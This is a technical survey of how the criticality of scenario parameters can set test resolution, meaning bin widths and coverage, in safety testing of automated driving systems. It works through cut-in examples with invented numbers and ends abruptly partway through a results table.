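# Using the criticality of scenario parameters to set test resolution in the safety verification of automated systems

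## Scenario parameters, test resolution and the meaning of criticality

Scenario-based testing checks whether an automated system, such as a self-driving car, is safe. Engineers describe the kinds of situation the system may meet, derive individual tests from each description, and run the system through those tests, mostly in simulation. The traditional alternative for cars is to drive a very long distance on real roads and draw statistical conclusions from the results. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues pointed out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) that this distance is too long to be practical for highly automated vehicles. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), Putze, de Graaff and colleagues called scenario-based development the state of the art for automated driving.

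Each test needs exact values for quantities such as speed, distance and temperature. These quantities vary continuously, so nobody can test every value. Engineers therefore have to decide how finely to divide each range, which affects both the cost of testing and which failures the tests find. One approach is to divide a range finely where it matters for safety and coarsely elsewhere. This requires a score for how much a quantity matters, usually called its criticality.

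### From operating conditions to a runnable test

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The ODD of a motorway driving system might include daylight, dry or wet roads and speeds up to 130 km/h, and exclude snow. To use such conditions in testing, engineers express them as scenario parameters, which are quantities that describe the operating conditions of a test. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "influential factor" for much the same thing and gives sun angle and road friction as examples. Engineers cannot always choose the parameters freely, because the European Union sets some of them in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

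A logical scenario is a type of situation described by parameters with ranges. One example is the cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle. The cut-in is one of three scenario types in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), the regulation describes a cut-in by the initial speeds of the two vehicles and the sideways speed of the one changing lanes. The initial distance between the vehicles also strongly affects the outcome.

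A concrete scenario is a logical scenario with one value fixed for every parameter, which makes it a runnable test. The ranges *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ of a logical scenario's *n* parameters span an *n*-dimensional space, and each concrete scenario is a point in it.

Practitioners have not always used these terms consistently. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, note that the original definition left it unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. For testing, it must fix only the starting conditions and some rule for how the other road users behave, because the test is meant to reveal how the automated vehicle reacts.

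As an example with invented numbers, suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway when a slower car, traveling at a steady 20 m/s, cuts in ahead of it. The logical scenario has two parameters: the automated car's speed, from 20 to 35 m/s, and the gap between the cars when the other car cuts in, from 10 to 60 m. A speed of 30 m/s with a gap of 25 m is one concrete scenario.

To get a finite number of tests, engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals called bins. In the illustration, they might divide the gap into five bins 10 m wide and the speed into three bins 5 m/s wide. A bin combination takes one bin from each parameter, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 combinations. One of them is a gap of 20 to 30 m with a speed of 25 to 30 m/s. Test resolution is how finely the ranges are divided, stated as either bin widths or bin counts.

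Coverage is the share of required bin combinations in which at least one test has run. If the engineers in the illustration have run tests in 12 of the 15 combinations, coverage is 80%. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and require 100% coverage. They count every combination as required unless it is provably impossible or irrelevant to safety.

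### Why resolution is a problem

Full coverage is more informative when the bins are narrower. In the same constructed example, suppose the automated car travels at 30 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react to the cut-in and then brakes at 6 m/s². It is closing on the other car at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 5 m before braking starts. The gap shrinks by another 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 m while the automated car slows to the other car's speed. Any initial gap shorter than about 13.3 m therefore ends in a collision.

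Suppose the engineers test the middle of each 10 m bin. The shortest gap they test is 15 m, at which the car avoids a collision with 1.7 m to spare. All five tests pass and coverage of the gap is 100%, yet every cut-in at a gap between 10 and 13.3 m would cause a crash. With bins 2 m wide, the engineers would have tested gaps of 11 m and 13 m and seen a collision at both.

A test at the edge of the range, 10 m, would also have caught this failure, but failures do not always occur at the edge. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a simulated intersection where low values of two parameters let the other vehicle cross first and high values let the automated vehicle cross first. The two vehicles collided at intermediate values. Testing only the extremes would have made the intersection appear safe.

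Neurohr and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that any division of a continuous range leaves gaps between the tested values, and that safety violations may lie in those gaps. Testing therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that a small change in a parameter leads to only a small change in the outcome. If this holds, one test can represent its whole bin. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also treats smoothness as an assumption that, once shown to be valid, lends credibility to conclusions from a finite set of simulations. It is not safe to assume smoothness by default for automated vehicles, because many of them use machine learning to interpret sensor data, and such software can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input.

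The obvious response is to make all the bins narrow, but the number of tests then grows out of control. With ten values for each parameter, every additional parameter multiplies the number of combinations by ten:

| Parameters | Tests, with ten values each | Running time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 7 | 10 million | 116 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 317 years |

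A cut-in could easily have ten parameters: the speeds of both cars, the sideways speed, the gap, road friction, slope, curve radius, lane width, rainfall and sun angle. A thousand simulators working in parallel would still need about 116 days for the ten-parameter case. Ten values per parameter may also be too few, and halving all the bin widths would multiply the number of tests by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. De Gelder and Op den Camp use the common name for this exponential growth, the "curse of dimensionality", and conclude that fewer parameters are preferable. Dropping a parameter is risky, though, if it turns out to affect safety.

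Uneven resolution is a less drastic option. If three of the ten parameters strongly affect safety and the other seven barely do, using ten bins for each of the three and two for each of the seven gives 10³ × 2⁷ = 128,000 combinations, which takes about 36 hours at one second per test. The reduction comes entirely from the seven coarsely divided parameters, so it is only as reliable as the judgment that they barely affect safety.

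### Two meanings of criticality

A criticality score is supposed to supply that judgment, but the literature uses "criticality" for two different things. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, acknowledges that both researchers and industry define the term ambiguously.

Criticality more commonly means how dangerous a particular traffic situation is. Westhofen and colleagues define it as the combined risk of the road users involved if the situation continues. The best-known metric of this kind is time to collision, the time left until two vehicles collide if both keep their course and speed. In the constructed cut-in illustration, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 15 m gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds and a gap of 40 m gives 4 seconds. Time to collision describes one moment, but engineers can score a whole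 test run by the lowest value reached.

Researchers use such scores mainly to find dangerous tests. Neurohr and colleagues describe metrics that assign each simulated run a number between 0 and 1, with a threshold above which the run counts as critical. Zhang and colleagues use "critical scenarios" to mean scenarios with a potential risk of harm. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), most research ranks scenarios by criticality to concentrate on a small, dangerous subset. All of this work scores situations or test runs. A clearer name for the score is a safety measure, meaning a number computed from one test run that measures how close the run came to harm. Another example is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run.

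Stefani and colleagues use "criticality" in the other sense, to mean parameter criticality, which is a property of a parameter or part of its range. In their approach, the more that parameter or part influences safety, the more finely engineers should divide it.

The two kinds of score can differ sharply. In another simulated scenario from the *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis* study, runs varied widely in how dangerous they were, but one of the three parameters, a speed, had negligible influence on the outcome. That speed was therefore not a critical parameter, even though some of the runs were critical. An engineer who confused the two scores might divide the speed range finely wherever a dangerous run had occurred, and waste most of the extra tests.

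A parameter's criticality can also vary within its range. In the cut-in illustration, lengthening the gap from 12 to 14 m turns a collision into a near miss, while lengthening it from 52 to 54 m only makes a safe run slightly safer. There is therefore little reason to divide the upper end of the range as finely as the lower end.

Although the two meanings are distinct, engineers usually derive the second from the first. They run tests, compute a safety measure for each, and check how the measure changes with a parameter. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) takes a related approach with recorded traffic. Its hypothesis is that certain factors, such as an obstructed view between two road users, often precede a rise in measured criticality, and it proposes assessing the strength of that association. Recorded traffic can show that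 a factor and danger tend to occur together, but not necessarily that one causes the other. Simulation is better suited to showing causation because engineers can change one parameter and hold the rest fixed.

When a parameter's criticality score is derived from a safety measure, the parameter can score highly only if the measure registers its effect. Time to collision works well when one car follows another. At intersections, however, it is often infinite, as Westhofen and colleagues explain, because its simple motion model rarely predicts that two crossing vehicles will be in exactly the same place at the same time. An analysis that relied only on time to collision could therefore rate an intersection parameter as unimportant because the measure failed to detect the danger. Experts can also assign criticality scores from their knowledge of the system, without test runs.

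### Bin size from a criticality defined in advance

Stefani and colleagues give the plainest version of the idea of basing test resolution on parameter criticality, in their method for certifying AI systems in aviation. The criticality of each parameter, *c*, determines the size of its bins, and engineers must define *c* in advance. Bins that are too large may leave dangerous gaps undetected, while bins that are too small make the analysis too resource-intensive. Stefani and colleagues therefore call an appropriate criticality measure an important step in balancing the two.

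They give no formula for the criticality measure *c* and no rule for converting its value into a bin width. In their demonstration, on an aircraft collision avoidance system, they relied on expert knowledge and assumed that criticality was constant across each parameter's range, which produced bins of constant width. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and leave deriving criticality from data or simulation to future work. Setting the scores in advance is also difficult if they are to come from test runs, because someone has to run a first set of tests before knowing where tests are most needed.

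To set test resolution by criticality, engineers first define the parameters, their limits and a safety measure. They then score each parameter and, if there are several, combine the scores. They convert the result into bin widths and refine them as test results come in. Finally, they check whether the resolution was fine enough and judge what they can conclude about safety from the finished coverage.

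## Defining the parameters, their limits and the safety measure

The choice of parameters, ranges and safety measure can change which tests fail. Stefani and colleagues first group related parameters, then work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, exclude the combinations that need no test, and finally divide the ranges into bins. Grouping comes first because it changes which parameters exist, so engineers who set limits or bins before grouping would have to redo them.

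### Choosing the parameters

Engineers can use a checklist to identify parameters from the ODD. The German research project Pegasus described motorways in six layers, and a follow-up project extended the scheme to cities. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (Lotto, Nagler and Radic, 2022) gives the weather, the number of lanes, the number of road users and the speed of a cyclist as examples of parameters from these layers. Bins need an ordered scale, so engineers have to turn categories into numbers where they can. For example, Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing times of day with ranges of illuminance. Their method does not handle categories that have no natural order.

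A long list of parameters may still omit one that matters. In 2024, de Gelder and Op den Camp checked the United Nations' choice of cut-in parameters by simulating real cut-ins twice, once with the other car's recorded movement and once with the simplified movement that the parameters describe. They took 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each at ten following distances with four driver models. If the parameters are good, a driver model should pass both versions of a run or fail both.

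Adding the other car's acceleration to the UN's parameters improved the agreement. Leaving out its sideways speed, so that the car appears in the new lane instantly, usually made the agreement much worse. Most of the errors were false alarms, because the driver model had less time to react. The best set of parameters also varied with the driver model and the pass criterion, so different automated vehicles may need different sets.

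A list of starting values does not determine how other road users behave during the test. In *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025) measured how much this matters by simulating an automated vehicle driving straight across an intersection while another vehicle approached from the right. The other vehicle kept a constant speed, adjusted its speed to provoke a collision up to a set point, or kept trying to provoke one until the end. With eight versions of the automated vehicle, this came to 435,456 test cases.

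The vehicle that provoked a collision until the end generally caused the most crashes. The one that stopped adjusting partway caused more crashes than a vehicle at constant speed when the automated vehicle had no emergency braking, and fewer when it did. The other road user's behavior may therefore change the result of a comparison between two automated vehicles. Glasmacher and colleagues advise against comparing results from scenarios without knowing in detail how the scenarios were designed. They tested only one type of scenario but expect similar effects in others. They recommend a vehicle that provokes collisions for finding failures and a specific driver model for realistic behavior.

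### Setting the ranges

The ODD fixes some ranges directly, such as a top speed of 130 km/h. For others, such as the gap at a cut-in, engineers have to look at real traffic. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, start from how rare a situation must be before testers may ignore it. They found 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of recorded driving, or 4.71 per hour, and looked for ranges that satisfy this equation:

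cut-ins per hour × probability that a cut-in falls outside the ranges = tolerated rate

If the tolerated rate is one cut-in per ten hours, about 2.1% of cut-ins may fall outside the parameter ranges. The paper's ranges for this rate start at a gap of 3.14 m. For one cut-in per hundred hours, the smallest gap drops to 0.9 m. Other combinations of ranges would meet the same rates, because engineers can widen one range and narrow another. The stricter limit is an extrapolation, since 63 hours of driving contain little evidence about events that happen once in a hundred hours.

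The probabilities come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and adds up the curves. Bell curves never reach zero, so some of the probability would have fallen on impossible negative gaps. Working with the logarithm of the gap avoided this.

### Grouping related parameters

Engineers can often merge parameters that describe similar conditions. Stefani and colleagues give the example of combining the type and intensity of precipitation into a single condition. Reducing six weather conditions to three in this way would halve the number of bin combinations in the whole test program.

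Grouping can also hide a dangerous distinction. In the constructed cut-in illustration, suppose engineers combine rain and snow into one parameter with the values none, light and heavy. They test in heavy rain, where the automated car can still brake at 6 m/s². With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a gap of 20 m, the car avoids a collision with 6.7 m to spare. Heavy precipitation then counts as covered for that gap and speed. In heavy snow, however, the car might brake at only 3 m/s². It would then need 21.7 m and would crash, but the coverage figure would not show that this test was missing.

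Stefani and colleagues recommend checking each group with a sensitivity analysis, or splitting it temporarily to see whether new dangerous behavior appears. Their own demonstration had too few parameters to need grouping, so they have not yet shown how well these checks work.

### Dependencies and impossible combinations

Some parameters constrain each other. Stefani and colleagues distinguish dependencies that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data.

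Some combinations of parameter values are provably impossible under the laws of physics. For example, suppose the parameters of a cut-in include the automated car's speed and its closing speed, each divided into four 10 m/s bins from 0 to 40 m/s. The closing speed cannot exceed the automated car's speed unless the other car is reversing. This rules out 6 of the 16 combinations, whatever software the automated car runs. In the aircraft study, similar reasoning removed altitude differences too large for the aircraft to close in the time left. Stefani and colleagues keep any combination they are unsure about.

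Other dependencies have no exact formula. Drivers tend to slow down in heavy rain, for instance, but not by a fixed amount. For these, engineers have to use recordings to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) does this for the gap and speed difference at a cut-in, using 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan program.

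Kernel density estimation is one way to build such a model. Another is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which parameters depend directly on which others, with a probability distribution for each parameter given the ones it depends on. A third is a copula, a function that describes the dependence between parameters separately from how each one varies on its own. Lotto and colleagues explain that copulas rest on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution *F* of *n* parameters has the form

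*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Here *F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that parameter *i* is at most *x*ᵢ, and *C* is the copula. When there are many parameters, a vine copula builds *C* from copulas that each link only two parameters.

The dependence can greatly affect estimates of risk. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) gives an example from structural engineering, a simulated dome under several loads. With the distribution of each load unchanged, replacing independent loads with loads linked by a simple copula cut the estimated probability of failure by a factor of about ten, and using a vine copula instead cut it by a further factor of about ten.

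A statistical model does not by itself reduce the number of bins, however. It gives every combination a probability, but full coverage still requires testing the improbable ones. Two parameters with ten bins each have 100 combinations whether or not engineers fit a copula. To reduce that number, engineers have to drop the combinations below some probability, which Stefani and colleagues allow only if the certification authority agrees.

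The authority has good reason to be cautious. Suppose engineers drop 30 rare combinations that together make up 30 in every million cut-ins. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would meet one about 1.4 times a day. Stefani and colleagues also warn that a correlation in the data may not reflect a cause, so a limit based on it may be misleading. A less risky use of the model is to decide which untested combinations to run first.

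### Choosing a safety measure

Westhofen and colleagues describe dozens of possible safety measures. Three common ones are:

- **Time to collision (TTC)**, for two cars in the same lane, equals *d* / (*v*₁ − *v*₂), where *d* is the gap, *v*₁ the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car ahead. If the car behind is not faster, TTC is infinite.
- **Post-encroachment time (PET)** is for road users whose paths cross. It is the time between one of them leaving the shared area and the other entering it: PET = *t*(second enters) − *t*(first leaves). If one car leaves the area 4.0 seconds into the run and another enters at 5.2 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds.
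- **Required deceleration** is the constant braking that would just prevent a collision. If the car ahead keeps its speed, it equals (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² / (2*d*).

These measures can rank the same situations differently. A gap of 15 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s both give a TTC of 1.5 s, but the required deceleration is 3.3 m/s² in the first case and 6.7 m/s² in the second.

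The choice of measure can also change how many tests fail. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran 3,620 cut-in simulations for each driver model. A model based on the UN regulation collided in 349 of them, but its TTC fell below 1 second in 2,249. A second model from the regulation, meant to represent a careful and competent human driver, collided in 538 runs but had a TTC below 1 second in only 457. In some collisions, the other car hit the automated car from the side without ever being in front of it, so there was no TTC to calculate. Thresholds vary too. *AgentDrive* (2026) treats a TTC of 1 second as the limit for a near miss and counts a run as unsafe only below 0.5 seconds.

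Using several measures helps only if they capture different things. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that established measures were largely redundant, with correlations above 0.69 between every pair. A measure of the sideways effort needed to avoid a collision had correlations below 0.15 with TTC and similar measures, so it added information.

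Westhofen and colleagues propose choosing measures by elimination. Experts list the application's requirements, rank them by importance, and go through them in order, removing every measure that fails one. If no measure is left, they relax the requirements or look for more measures.

In the worked example, an automated car turns left at an intersection across the path of an oncoming car. The scenario has two parameters, one ranging from 0 to 40 and the other from 5 to 50. The plan is to simulate randomly chosen combinations, fit a regression model that predicts the safety measure from the two parameters, and search that model for the most dangerous values. The safety measure therefore has to work at intersections and rank runs from less to more dangerous. It also has to be reliable, meaning that it should not jump when the danger changes slightly, or the regression model will fit poorly.

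Westhofen and colleagues narrowed 43 measures to 14. They dropped TTC and seven related measures because these depend on a predicted collision and therefore often fail at intersections. They also dropped a measure that only records whether an accident happened, because it does not provide a ranking. The remaining 14 include PET and required deceleration. Their judgments rely heavily on expert opinion, since they found no suitable published evidence for many of the properties. Their companion website, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, says that any concrete use requires its own detailed analysis.

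Reliability is especially important for setting test resolution. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of time to brake, which is the time left to prevent a collision by braking. A small change in the other car's direction can raise this measure from a low value to infinity, because the motion model no longer predicts a collision. Direction would then look like an extremely critical parameter at that point, even though the real danger had barely changed.

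### Joining several requirements

A test run often has to meet several requirements, and engineers may want a single number for all of them, such as a weighted sum. For example, the trajectory criticality index, which Westhofen and colleagues review, adds weighted terms for acceleration and for the room left to correct speed and course.

A weighted sum can hide a failure. Suppose the automated car must stay at least 2 m from the car ahead and must not brake harder than 8 m/s², to protect the car behind. Engineers express each result as a margin, which is the distance from the limit divided by the limit. A negative margin means the car broke the requirement.

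| | Smallest gap | Gap margin | Hardest braking | Braking margin | Average margin | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.5 m | −0.25 | 2 m/s² | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Run B | 2.5 m | 0.25 | 6 m/s² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The car came too close in run A, but both runs have the same average because gentle braking in run A offset the short gap. Giving the gap more weight would fix this case, but as long as both requirements have some weight, a large margin on one can still cancel out a small enough violation of the other. The worst margin avoids this because it is negative whenever the car breaks either requirement.

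Taking the worst value also does not introduce jumps. If no single margin changes by more than 0.1 per meter of gap, the worst margin cannot either. However, taking the worst value ignores every requirement except the one closest to failure. In run A, a parameter that slightly changed the braking would not affect the worst margin and would seem unimportant. Engineers can catch such effects by also keeping the separate margins.

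### The cut-in example in full

The constructed cut-in example can now have a complete definition, which the later calculations use. All its numbers are invented for illustration. A car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle and keeps a constant speed. The scenario has four parameters:

| Parameter | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the cut-in | *d* | 10 to 70 m |
| Closing speed | *v* | 0 to 15 m/s |
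| Reaction time | *t* | 0.3 to 0.7 s |
| Braking deceleration | *a* | 3 to 9 m/s² |

During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by *v*·*t*. The automated vehicle then brakes until it matches the other car's speed, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. Its average closing speed over that time is *v*/2, so the gap shrinks by another *v*²/(2*a*). The safety measure is the remaining gap:

*M* = *d* − *v*·*t* − *v*²/(2*a*)

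A negative *M* means a collision, and its size is the extra distance the vehicle would have needed. Within these ranges, *M* runs from −38 m to 70 m.

Four runs of the illustration, all with a gap of 25 m, show why *M* is more suitable here than TTC or required deceleration calculated at the moment of the cut-in:

| *v* | *t* | *a* | TTC at cut-in | Required deceleration at cut-in | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
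| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 11.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.7 s | 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 9.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 2.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 1.7 s | 4.5 m/s² | −1.3 m |

TTC and required deceleration are identical in the top three rows, so an analysis based on either would show no effect from reaction time or braking. In the last row, the required deceleration is 4.5 m/s² and the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², but it still crashes because it travels 7.5 m closer to the other car before it starts to brake. By then it would need 6.4 m/s².

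*M* does not measure how severe a crash is. When the vehicle hits the other car while braking, the speed difference at impact is √(−2*aM*). If *M* is −1 m, the difference is 2.4 m/s when the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and 4.2 m/s when it brakes at 9 m/s².

The example simplifies the choice of parameters. Reaction time and braking depend partly on the vehicle itself, so real testers would vary conditions that affect them, such as visibility and road friction. The example also combines the two cars' speeds into one parameter, the closing speed. The formula for *M* uses only the difference between the speeds, but each car's speed would matter if the other car braked. Like the example, the UN regulation's cut-in clause, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, assumes that the other car keeps its speed. The example also assumes that the other car enters the lane instantly, a simplification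 that usually produced false alarms in de Gelder and Op den Camp's 2024 study.

The ranges for reaction time and braking include the values in both of the UN regulation's driver models, which are 0.35 seconds with 6 m/s² and 0.6 seconds with 7.59 m/s². The ranges for gap and closing speed are narrower than some in the literature. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses gaps of up to 90 m and closing speeds of up to 20 m/s, and includes cars that are pulling away. The example also excludes gaps below 10 m, which occur in real traffic, so even full coverage of its ranges would provide no evidence about them.

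In the example, engineers divide the gap into six bins of 10 m and the closing speed into three bins of 5 m/s, and keep all 18 combinations. In 12 of these, *M* stays positive even with the slowest reaction and the weakest braking in the ranges, but only if the automated vehicle notices the other car and brakes as intended. The tests are meant to check whether it does, so physics alone cannot exclude these 12 combinations. If the vehicle's software failed to recognize the other car, it could crash from a gap of 60 m. Engineers may still be able to test the 12 more coarsely.

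## Scoring parameters by expert judgement and by how often values occur

The 18 bin combinations in the cut-in example are all the same size. To vary the size, engineers need a criticality score for each parameter or part of its range. They can get these scores before running any tests, either from experts or from recordings that show how often each value occurs.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

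Carmakers already have a standard way to collect expert judgments about danger. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) outlines the procedure. Engineers list possible malfunctions, such as unwanted acceleration, and consider each one in different driving situations. They then rate every combination that could cause harm on three scales:

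- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very often). Engineers can take many of these ratings from published tables, such as those of the German automotive industry association.
- **Controllability** is how easily an average driver could prevent the harm. It runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

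A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the strictest measures. When all three ratings are above zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

Engineers could use the same scales to rate parts of a parameter's range. In the constructed cut-in example, experts might rate a failure to brake as S3, E2 and C3 at closing speeds of 10 to 15 m/s, and as S1, E4 and C3 at 0 to 5 m/s. Both sets of ratings add up to 8, so both parts of the range would get level B and be tested at the same resolution.

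Controllability is the same in both cases because the rating generally rises to C3 from automation level 3 upward, where nobody has to supervise the car constantly and the person inside may be unable to take over. The rating then no longer helps distinguish one part of a parameter's range from another.

Multiplying the ratings would give a finer score than the four levels, but the resulting ranking can depend on how the classes are numbered. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a size. For example, the scale does not imply that a fatal injury is three times as bad as a light one. Suppose one situation is S1 and E4, and another is S3 and E1. Their products are 4 and 3. If the standard had numbered the severity classes 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the products would be 4 and 10, reversing the ranking of the same two situations.

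Classes also hide differences between situations. E3 covers situations that take up 1% to 10% of driving time, so two situations with that rating can differ almost tenfold in exposure. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a grid of frequency and severity classes can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and can do worse than chance when the frequent hazards are the mild ones.

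Experts also disagree with each other. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all involving unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

Agreement in everyday practice is probably lower, because the reviewers had gone through a calibration phase, were checking existing analyses, and dealt with only one malfunction. The 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. A difference of one class on any of the three scales can change the integrity level.

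Language models are not yet a clear improvement, though newer ones may do better. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.26 out of 1 at predicting integrity levels, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Controllability was the hardest rating to predict. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the rate at which they dismissed hazards that needed safety measures, from 15% to 41%.

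### Looking for the causes of danger

The German research project VVM, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, started from circumstances in traffic, whereas hazard analysis starts from malfunctions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues introduced the project's method in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2021) and revised it in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (2023). They look for "criticality phenomena", factors associated with greater danger, such as an obstructed view.

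The analysis has four main steps:

1. Engineers collect possible phenomena from experts, guidelines, accident databases and traffic recordings. They define each one precisely enough for software to find it in data.
2. They use a safety measure to estimate how strongly the phenomenon is associated with danger. If the association is too weak, they redefine the phenomenon or drop it.
3. They model what causes the phenomenon and how it increases danger, unless an existing model already explains it.
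4. They check the model against evidence and improve or discard it if it explains too little.

The causal steps matter for test resolution. Suppose recordings show that near misses after cut-ins are more common in rain. The wet road may lengthen the braking distance, or spray may make the automated car detect the other car later. Engineers should divide road friction finely in the first case and visibility in the second, but they cannot tell which case applies from the association with rain alone.

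Neurohr and colleagues assume that the number of relevant phenomena is manageable and that these phenomena leave traces in a growing body of data and knowledge. They consider their evidence for both assumptions inconclusive, and it comes only from work on highly automated passenger cars in German cities. The second assumption is especially uncertain for dangers that affect only automated vehicles. For instance, low sun that blinds a camera may leave no trace in the accident records of human drivers. The project therefore looked separately for phenomena that matter only to vehicles with sensors.

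The method produces a list of phenomena with explanations, which helps engineers decide which parameters to include. It does not produce numbers, so to set bin widths they would also need to quantify each effect, for example with causal or variance-based measures.

### Using exposure as the score

Exposure provides a number directly. For the constructed cut-in illustration, suppose that recordings gave the following invented shares:

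| Gap | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m | 60–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins | 5% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

| Closing speed | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins | 80% | 17% | 3% |

Suppose also that gap and closing speed are independent and that values are spread evenly within each bin.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, use exposure both to choose test values and to decide when testing is sufficient. They start by estimating a probability density *f* for each parameter, usually from recorded traffic. Each test value represents an interval from *a* to *b*, and its contribution to coverage is the probability of that interval:

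Pr(*a* ≤ *X* ≤ *b*) = ∫ₐᵇ *f*(*x*) d*x*

In the illustration, a test value for gaps of 30 to 40 m contributes 25%. If the parameters are independent, their contributions multiply, so a test with this gap and a closing speed of 0 to 5 m/s contributes 25% × 80% = 20%. Coverage here means the share of real traffic that the tests represent, not the share of bin combinations.

To choose the intervals, Weissensteiner and Stettinger draw many values from the density and apply k-means clustering. This algorithm sorts values into *k* groups so that each value is close to the mean of its group. The group means become the test values. The total variance *V* has two parts:

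*V* = *W* + *B*

*W* is the average variance within the groups and *B* is the variance between their means. Because *V* is fixed, minimizing *W* also maximizes *B*. The test values are then close to the values they represent and far from each other.

Clustering alone can produce wide groups where values are rare. In the illustration, suppose it put all gaps from 10 to 30 m in one group. The longer gaps are three times as common as the shorter ones, so the mean would be 22.5 m. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car would pass a test at this mean gap with 9.2 m to spare, and the engineers would miss the collisions at gaps below 13.3 m.

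Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore limit the variance within each group and adjust the groups until all of them comply. The group in the illustration has a variance of about 27 m², so engineers would have to split it if the limit were lower. However, the limit is stricter for more probable groups, so groups of rare values may still be wide.

Their two acceptance criteria correspond to these two quantities:

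- **Coverage** must reach a threshold. They suggest 99.73%, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean.
- **Variance** must stay below a limit in every concrete scenario. If the parameters are independent, their variances add up, so limiting each one also limits the total.

A variance is hard to interpret on its own, so they compare it with a reference case. If a parameter is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and engineers divide its range into *j* equal parts, the variance within each part is 1/(12*j*²). They multiply each group's variance by its probability and find the *j* for which 1/(12*j*²) equals the result. They call *r* = 1/*j* the residual risk. It describes how coarsely the range is divided and is not the probability of an accident.

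The criteria can also work together, so that coarser testing has to reach higher coverage. Weissensteiner and Stettinger give this example:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250*r* + 10)

The required coverage is 93.3% for *r* = 0.02 and 97.1% for *r* = 0.1. The formula is meant to demonstrate the idea, so its constants have no safety justification.

The method was applied to two logical scenarios at an intersection, using recorded trajectories. The parameters were the other road user's speed, heading, sideways position in the lane and time of arrival. In one scenario, heading and position were strongly correlated, so they were clustered together.

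| | Test values using recorded densities | Test values assuming uniform densities | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
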